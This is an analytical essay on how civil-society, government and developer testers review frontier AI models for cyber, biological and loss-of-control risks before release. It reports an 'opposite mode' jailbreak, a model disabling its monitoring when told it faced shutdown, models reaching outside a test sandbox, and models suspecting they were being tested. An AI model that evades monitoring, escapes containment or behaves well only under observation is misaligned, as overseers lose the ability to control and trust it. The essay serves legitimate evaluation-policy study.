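# Civil-society experts and the pre-release review of frontier AI models for national security risks

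## What pre-release review is and who takes part

In a pre-release review, reviewers examine an AI model's dangerous capabilities, and the measures meant to contain them, before the developer offers the model to customers or the public. Most reviews concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it might act outside the control of the people running it.

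Developers do most pre-release review themselves. Government laboratories in the United States and the United Kingdom test some models by agreement with the developers. Researchers at think tanks, advocacy groups and non-profit evaluators work outside both groups. We call them public-interest reviewers because they assess models for the public's benefit and neither sell nor govern them. Developers invite some of these reviewers to see a model early. The rest have to judge it from what the developer publishes.

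### From training to release

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is now an old model, but OpenAI published a fairly full account of how it went from training to release. The company first trained the model to predict the next word across a large body of text, then adjusted it using human ratings of its answers. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, training finished in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts that month. Over the following months, they tested successive versions, from an early one that followed instructions but had few safeguards to precursors of the released model. The raw model from the first stage was less useful to them because they found it hard to draw revealing behaviour out of it.

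A developer's staff can use a model long before anyone outside the company sees it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to help draw up the categories for its content filters, label the data for training them, and copy-edit the system card. Those uses posed little risk, but a more capable model that evades human control could do so inside the company, with no customer involved. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with biosecurity, where rules govern research inside a laboratory whether or not anything ever leaves it. Outsiders seldom have access at this stage, though a few developers have begun to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work for a period with a company's internal models, records and staff. Official guidance has also started to cover this stage. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices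 for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review, these include a structured risk assessment before a training run starts and the use of independent external auditors.

Outsiders take part mainly in the testing stage, and what they find depends heavily on when they test. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles speech as well as text, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive snapshots between early March and late June. Ten started on early checkpoints, saved copies of a model still in development. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and the full iPhone app only in the last. A flaw in a March checkpoint may be gone by June, and the app may have introduced a new one. A tester's warning or reassurance therefore means little without the model version and the test date.

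Many developers then give limited access to chosen customers or partners before opening the model to everyone. A June 2026 US executive order, EO 14409, encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

After general release, anyone with an account can in principle probe the model, but many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not ban or sue people who test in good faith. Developers also change their products after release, and a pre-release review can reveal little about a tool added even a month later. Within weeks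 of GPT-4's launch, OpenAI connected the system behind ChatGPT to outside services through plug-ins. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the GPT-4 testers, had already worried about what would happen once a model that was "frozen" during testing got access to the internet. OpenAI said that it had tested the plug-ins before launching them.

### What the testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech and advice on self-harm and illegal acts, then used automatic classifiers and human analysts to judge how often the answers contained such material. Because the test stays the same, the developer can run it on every checkpoint and compare the results. However, an evaluation can reveal only the problems its designers thought to test for.

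Red teaming is less structured. Testers try to get harmful behaviour or assistance out of the model, thinking as an attacker would, and follow up whatever looks promising. OpenAI began with a guess about which areas carried the most risk, had experts test them, adjusted the list, and repeated the exercise as it added new protections. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), an article for the *Financial Times*, describes how Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could serve as a nerve agent. He then used plug-ins that gave the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and had it find a place to make the compound. A fixed list of questions would be unlikely to include that sequence. But this was one expert's session, and it does not show how far someone without his training would have got.

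Safeguards are measures meant to prevent people from misusing a model's capabilities. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests, ran classifiers over its traffic to detect abuse, and warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking the rules. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past such safeguards, and some early ones were very simple. In one example published by OpenAI, a user told GPT-4 to answer every question twice, once as usual and once in "opposite mode". The model refused a racist request in its usual answer but fulfilled it in the "opposite mode" answer. OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, while the underlying capabilities of the trained model "remain latent". Serious review therefore has to treat capability and safeguards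 separately. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may give the same answer to a direct question as one that is unable to help, but only the first becomes dangerous when someone finds the right jailbreak.

Some or all of the results appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. For most public-interest reviewers, this is the main evidence they will have. The developer writes the card and chooses the examples, which OpenAI described in the GPT-4 card as cherry-picked to illustrate particular concerns. When a card reports outside testing, Bommasani and colleagues want the developer to disclose how much time the testers had, how deep their access went, whether it paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish. Without those facts, they warn, readers may mistake a limited test for an assurance of safety. They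 give the example of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested OpenAI's o3 model before release on a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. They think the episode showed the need for firmer norms before anyone applies the same methods to critical safety questions.

### Who takes part

The developer is the first and most important participant in pre-release review. Its staff have the model, the training records and the results of every earlier test, and they decide whether to release the model.

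Government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons and adversaries, which the developer may lack. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers also hire contractors, including specialist firms and individual scientists working by the hour.

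Non-profit evaluators design and run their own technical tests. METR measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks without human help, Apollo Research looks for deception and attempts to evade oversight, and SecureBio works on biological risks. This work goes back to GPT-4, when OpenAI arranged for the Alignment Research Center to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The centre, whose evaluation team later became METR, preliminarily concluded that the model probably could not yet do so. By late 2024, evaluations were producing more worrying results. Bommasani and colleagues quote one from the system card of OpenAI's o1, which built on a study led by Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research. When testers led the model to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that someone was monitoring it, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of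 cases.

Think tanks mostly produce written analysis. Those active in this field include the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and, in the United States, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Institute for Security and Technology. Their analysts know about arms control, military cyber operations or export policy, and they ask what a test result would mean for a real adversary or defence. They also design institutions. For example, FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory inside the Commerce Department alongside a stronger CAISI.

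Advocacy groups rarely test models themselves, but they press legislators and officials for rules on who may do so. After CAISI was created in 2025, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation urged lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority for its task. Another group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, comes to AI from a background in civil liberties.

Civil-society organisations can also influence how testing is done, without access to an unreleased model, by joining NIST's consortium on AI measurement. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that the consortium grew to more than 280 organisations, including non-profits. One of its task groups deals with chemical and biological security and another with evaluation methods. It is hard to tell how much the consortium has achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new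 name, scope and call for members* observed in May 2026 that NIST had not published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### First, second and third parties

A tester's relation to the developer is a better guide to how independent a test is than the kind of organisation the tester comes from. *The California Report*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024 and a group of academics published in June 2025, offers useful terms for this relation. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, a contractor tests the model for the developer. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator has no commercial or contractual tie to the developer.

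Bommasani and colleagues claim that third parties have three advantages. Thousands of them are willing to test models, far more than any company could employ. They come from more countries, disciplines and backgrounds than a developer's staff, so they notice different harms. They can also speak freely because they have no obligations to the developer.

The argument is persuasive for models already on the market but much weaker before release. Thousands of volunteers cannot examine a model that only a few dozen invited people may use, and the diversity of the testers depends on whom the developer invites. Testers are also less independent, because access to an unreleased model generally comes with an agreement, which is the kind of tie that the definition excludes. Under a strict reading, hardly anyone can be a third party to a pre-release test. Disclosures about payment and publishing matter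 so much because testers can only be more or less close to meeting the definition.

The GPT-4 red team shows that the categories of participant are hard to separate. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts and thanked about 40 testers by name in the system card, without giving their affiliations. Murgia gave affiliations for 14 of them, and several came from policy organisations. Heather Frase was a senior fellow at CSET. Lauren Kahn was a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, where she studied military uses of AI. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, and Roya Pakzad had founded Taraaz, a non-profit that works on technology and human rights. Civil-society experts therefore took part in pre-release review from very early on, and two of them worked on matters close to national security. Kahn examined how the model might assist a cyberattack on military systems, and Frase,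 as CSET confirmed, tested its potential for aiding crime.

The testers worked on the developer's terms, however. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour. Under the Californian definitions, that makes them second-party contractors, regardless of who employs them. Frase becomes a third party again when she comments, as a CSET researcher, on a model she has no contract to test. The same person can hold both positions within a week, so a reader who knows only that "a CSET researcher" looked at GPT-4 cannot tell whether the researcher did so as a contractor or as a third party.

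Payment does not seem to have stopped testers from speaking publicly. Kahn told the *Financial Times* that she had not expected the model to produce "quite such a detailed how-to", though she and other security testers found its answers considerably safer as the months went on. Testers with a national security perspective disagreed about how safe the result was. Frase argued that testing before launch was not enough, because systems behave differently in real use, and called for a public ledger of incidents.

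The selection of testers is the more serious worry. OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen people for their previous research or experience, that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruitment probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Some testers also returned for later work. Kahn, for example, is among those OpenAI thanked for testing GPT-4V, the version of the model that accepts images. Familiar testers are quicker and easier to trust with confidential material, but they are less likely to raise unexpected concerns.

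### From invitations to government agreements

Over the next three years, governments made the practice more formal. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the part on transparency calls on companies to inform the public about their safety practices and give more detail to trusted actors, including their home governments. Even under these written terms, a government could expect to learn more than a think tank.

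In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, dropping the word "safety". CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of major laboratories with such arrangements to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the underlying capability. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from across government may take part and pass on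 their views through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group.

CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That total is not a count of pre-release reviews, because the agreements also cover assessment after deployment and other research. NIST did not mention any role for public-interest reviewers, and the evaluators it described all work for the government.

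The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By mid-October the centre was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Older documents still use the name CAISI, and the order does not require anyone to change them.

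The duties NIST lists on its page for the renamed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include making voluntary agreements with private-sector developers "and evaluators", which could cover a body like METR if the centre chooses to read the phrase that way. Its unclassified evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of human control is not among them, although guidance the centre helped write in October 2026 deals with AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take.

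## When a model's capability is a national security risk

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model answers hard questions about viruses better than most virologists do. That is worrying, but it does not by itself show that anyone is in more danger. To show that the model is a national security risk, a reviewer has to establish four claims: that the model can do the task, that a particular actor does better with it than with the tools they would otherwise have (an improvement reviewers call uplift), that the safeguards fail to prevent that help, and that serious harm becomes more likely as a result.

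A model's knowledge does not establish that it gives users uplift, and uplift in a test does not establish that it adds much risk. An expert may get no uplift from a model because they already know what it can tell them. A novice may get help from it in a laboratory test but not at home, where filters block the questions. Even help that gets past the filters will add little risk if the people who want to misuse it cannot get the materials.

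Reviewers connect the claims with a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and their most common threat models concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. How much a capability matters depends on who is using it. Patient advice on basic laboratory technique could greatly help a student with bad intentions but would not help a state weapons programme. A more capable model might help the state programme, and a reviewer who considers only the student will miss that risk.

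### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model finds and exploits flaws in realistic, defended systems | The model gives correct answers and plans on tasks a weapon-maker would face | The model can hide its actions or get out of a closed test environment |
| Uplift | Attackers of a given skill succeed more often, or with less labour, than with existing tools | People with the model beat a control group without it, in the laboratory as well as on paper | There is no human attacker, so reviewers measure how often the model does such things unprompted |
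| Safeguards fail | Jailbreaks work, or the wrong people get approved accounts | Jailbreaks work, or some route to the model has no filter | Monitors miss the action or respond too late |
| Harm becomes likelier | There are enough willing attackers, and defenders are slow to fix flaws | Some people would try, and could overcome the other obstacles | The model has enough access to do damage that nobody can reverse |

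Capability is the easiest to test, because the tester needs only the model and a set of tasks. SecureBio's virology test works this way. Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmark contains 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2, a model the company released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Finding a vulnerability is only part of an attack, so a stronger test, such as UK AISI's cyber range, has the model attack a whole simulated network.

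When a model can carry out much of an attack by itself, assessing uplift means asking how little a person needs to know to start one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes in its definition of cyber risk both lower barriers for malicious actors, which increase the number of attackers, and greater damage from each attack. Defenders use the same capability. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics when his team scanned the Firefox browser. Each flaw that Mozilla repairs first is one that attackers can't use. The net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders get the model first and how quickly software makers issue fixes, so a hacking benchmark score isn't enough to determine it.

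Reviewers need to test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Findings about capability therefore apply to both products, even though findings about safeguards don't. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and somebody has to try to get past the safeguards to find out which.

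A filter can also fail because nobody switched it on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in which its bioweapon classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off for exchanges with contractors. The number of chats doesn't measure misuse, but the gap shows why a reviewer should ask about every route to a model, because tests of the public product would not have revealed this one.

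Loss of control fits the scheme least well, because the model is the actor. Anthropic put recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. In most of the scenarios, escaping was the only way to solve the task, so these rates can't be used to estimate how many escapes to expect in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The rate would be just as low if a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

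Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, into eight claims. Two of these are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outsiders can criticise eight claims more precisely than a single verdict of "low risk", but they still depend on the company for much of the evidence, including its records of how staff use the models.

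### Counting the added incidents

A simple formula shows what an estimate of added risk depends on:

added expected incidents = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

In an invented example, fifty people a year attempt a certain attack, and 0.2% of them succeed without the model. The expected number of incidents is then 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If the model multiplies the success rate by 1.4, the expected number rises to 0.14, so the model adds 0.04 incidents a year, or one every 25 years. If the factor were 0.74, the model would hinder the attackers and prevent 0.026 incidents a year. A factor of 2.62 would add 0.162 incidents a year, or about one every six years.

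The three factors are published estimates from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The attempts and the baseline are made up, and the results are not a forecast for any actual weapon.

Each term is hard to estimate in practice. Anthropic has blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. That wording leaves open whether any of them meant to make a weapon, and one company's blocked accounts reveal little about people who use other models or none. The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, although a helpful model may lead more people to try. If attempts in the example doubled to 100 while success rose 1.4 times, the model would add 0.18 incidents a year, more than the highest uplift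 factor adds on its own. The formula also omits severity, so it counts an attack that injures five people the same as one that starts an epidemic.

Developers also disagree about what "without the model" means. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline that has no generative AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. A comparison with 2021 counts everything AI has added since then as the new model's uplift, while a comparison with a competitor's model may show almost no uplift even if both models are dangerous. The comparison with a competitor is the right one for deciding what a single release changes. But if every company uses it, many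 small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single release caused.

The example also simplifies by applying a factor estimated for a single laboratory task to a whole attack. Suppose instead that the attack has five independent, equally hard steps, and that the attacker must complete them all. An overall success rate of 0.2% then means a success rate of about 29% at each step. If the model multiplies success by 1.4 at every step, the overall rate grows by 1.4 to the fifth power, or about 5.4 times, and the model adds 0.44 incidents a year instead of 0.04. But if the model helps with four steps and the attacker has no way to complete the fifth, it adds none. Real steps are seldom independent, since someone who completes one is more likely to complete the next. And no model can multiply success by 1.4 at a step where 80% of people already succeed, because the result would exceed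 100%.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with complex biological tasks in a real laboratory. Most of the team worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one member, Luca Righetti, was from METR. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

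Before being randomly assigned to groups, all participants took a four-hour course in using AI. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial provides evidence about uplift but not about safeguards.

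The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, a difference well within chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish it. The models were weaker on DNA assembly, where they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

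Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies in that range. For the three central tasks combined, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals extend below 1, so AI may have made no difference or slightly reduced the chance of success.

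This analysis came after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the outcome the researchers had registered in advance. But on that outcome, the team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help. The trial is better evidence against very large uplift, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

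The trial leaves the effect of 2026 models largely unknown. GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have released several generations of models since. If newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they have removed one of the obstacles that held the participants back. Participants also didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

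Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on the task and the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the people in the Cambridge trial would be a poor stand-in for a trained attacker.

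Reflection's trial used 2026 models, but it was small, it covered a single pathogen, and the participants only wrote plans. The difference between Beam and Kimi K3 was not statistically significant. The company's laboratory trials are still at an early stage. No results from a laboratory trial of a 2026 model appear to have been published, so developers are making release decisions without the most direct evidence of uplift.

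### How developers turn evidence into thresholds

Developers deal with this uncertainty by setting capability thresholds in advance. Each threshold describes a capability, and the developer commits to stronger protections once a model has it. The table lists the main thresholds and the latest determinations.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Latest determination |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Met by Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
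| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require | Not met by Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Significantly increase existing risks of severe harm | Met by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Met by Astra, September 2026 |

CB-1 concerns an amateur with a known weapon, while CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that lacks only the scarce expertise to design a new one. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model judged to be below CB-2 can still be dangerous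 if misused.

Two weeks before that card appeared, Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page about the policy that the change was meant to track the threat of concern more closely. The timing doesn't establish a motive, but verdicts from before and after 26 May are based on different tests. In September, Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

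In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined the most recent verdict, that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. He quoted results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. His objection is a good one, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has applied a threshold consistently if it decides what counts as enough only after seeing the score. Tests also become outdated, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September, found no new automated test for CB-2 since late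 May.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process through connected equipment with no human involved. The company also judges how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place so, at least on paper, it assesses risk separately from capability.

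OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much the burden of proof matters. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. After more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI had tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out the danger, whereas Anthropic was uncertain about CB-2 and still recorded that threshold as not crossed. Two companies with the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts simply because they differ on whether danger or safety must be proved.

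Thresholds with similar wording are hard to compare for the same reason. Anthropic places Mythos 5.2 below its Tier 2 for cyber, which describes a model that can run whole cyber operations autonomously. Tier 2 sounds close to OpenAI's Critical level, but the companies use different definitions and tests, so their verdicts do not show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.2.

Both companies also track the automation of AI research, which could lead to systems improving faster than people can supervise them. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times for Mythos 5.2, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that nobody could confidently place such a figure below 2. Anthropic at first treated the threshold as not met. The day after the release, it updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public,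 to acknowledge that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card was therefore out of date within a day.

OpenAI's levels may not last either. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds that in many cases date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

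### Whether surveillance belongs in the assessment

None of the twelve company policies that METR compared lists surveillance among its threat models. The closest entries are harmful manipulation, in Google DeepMind's policy, and unlawful discrimination, in Cohere's and NVIDIA's. CAISSI also does not include surveillance in its examples of "demonstrable risks" for its unclassified work.

The case for including domestic surveillance starts with the uplift a model could give a security service. Reading the messages of millions of people takes many analysts, and a capable model could do much of their work. If a hostile state used a model to read Americans' messages, even a narrow definition of national security would cover the harm. It would be odd to ignore the same capability when the agency is domestic. A national security assessment is also supposed to protect a country's free institutions,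 which its own government can damage.

However, surveillance relies on abilities that every good model has, such as reading, translating and summarising. Testers would struggle to find a threshold that separates dangerous models from useful ones, and delaying a release would do little when older models can already do most of this work. The remedy is probably laws on what agencies may collect and how they may use it. Review is also voluntary, and developers may be less willing to take part if its scope keeps growing.

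These objections are strong against a pass-or-fail test for surveillance before release, but much weaker against considering surveillance at all. The incident formula suits rare attacks that mostly fail, whereas surveillance may be lawful, continuous and successful, so an assessor would have to look at the cost per person watched and the legal limits on the agency. Government testers are badly placed to do this because they would be judging tools that their own colleagues may want to use. Groups with a civil-liberties background, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, do not have that conflict, but they can do little when they cannot examine the model or read the government contract.

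## Judging a model from published evidence

Most policy organisations never get to use an unreleased model. Their analysts read what the developer publishes, question specialists, and experiment with models already on sale. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good test of how much analysts can learn this way, because the company published a system card of more than 240 pages but let only about 50 organisations use the model.

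### The restricted release

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. In their tests, it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and browsers without human guidance, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations included utilities and healthcare providers, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos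 preview to more partners* noted that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

Anthropic had good reasons to restrict the model. A model that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The company expected other developers, some less careful, to build similar models soon, so defenders would get a head start only if they began at once. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous requests, and it planned to try new ones on a less risky model. It also could not publish its best evidence before the flaws were fixed, because that would have given attackers instructions. Its own scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model, so it gave up general sales by choice.

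The case for restricting the model looks stronger in hindsight. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of the model's findings had reached the affected software's maintainers, because humans have to check each one first. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before maintainers heard about most of them.

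These reasons leave open who should have had a say. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, published in Tech Policy Press, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras (2026) complained that Anthropic had not brought in a single accountability organisation, labour union or civil-society group. Scorah and Petras, who co-founded an alliance for AI accountability called Back Channel, wrote that the people who calculate AI's risks in the public interest "are not in the room". They called the decision to warn others laudable and put part of the blame on their own field, which they described as fragmented and underfunded.

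Their complaint is weak as a point about repairing software, since a labour union cannot patch a web browser, but much stronger as a point about priorities. By choosing who got the model, Anthropic also chose whose systems would be defended first, and a security engineer has no special authority to make that choice. The published record does not fully confirm the complaint, because Anthropic named its launch partners but not the 40 or more other organisations, and it declined to name those it added in June. The card also mentions tests by "various external groups, including government organizations", but does not list them there.

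### What outsiders can learn without the model

A close reader of a system card can check whether the reported evidence supports the developer's conclusion. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted the errors that would ruin the whole procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, against 6.6 for the ten who used its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But ten users of a still older model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6, which was better than the Opus 4.6 group. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the trial cannot reliably rank the models. It does support the more modest conclusion that no group's result was notable by Anthropic's standard, since every group averaged far more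 than the 1.8 errors below which Anthropic would have called the result notable.

Readers can also check whether a developer has kept to its own definitions. A model met Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, if it could "significantly help" certain attackers. In the April card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, and said it would probably reword the policy. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, and the April statement makes it less likely that it did so to suit Mythos 5. The statement also means that Anthropic judged Mythos Preview by the threshold's intended meaning rather than its literal wording.

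Reading the published evidence will not reveal everything a developer left out or got wrong. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview, an error that an outsider would have had little chance of catching.

Building a threat model helps analysts work out which missing facts matter. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie reasoned that Mythos Preview would be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices. But an attacker who knew one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, and Anthropic's engineers might not know enough to test for it. This reasoning identifies a danger that a test on web browsers would miss and supports their case for giving academic and specialist researchers access, but it does not establish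 that such an attacker exists or would succeed. UK AISI's first test left the question open because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of a simulated industrial network before reaching the industrial part. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version had completed that simulation by May.

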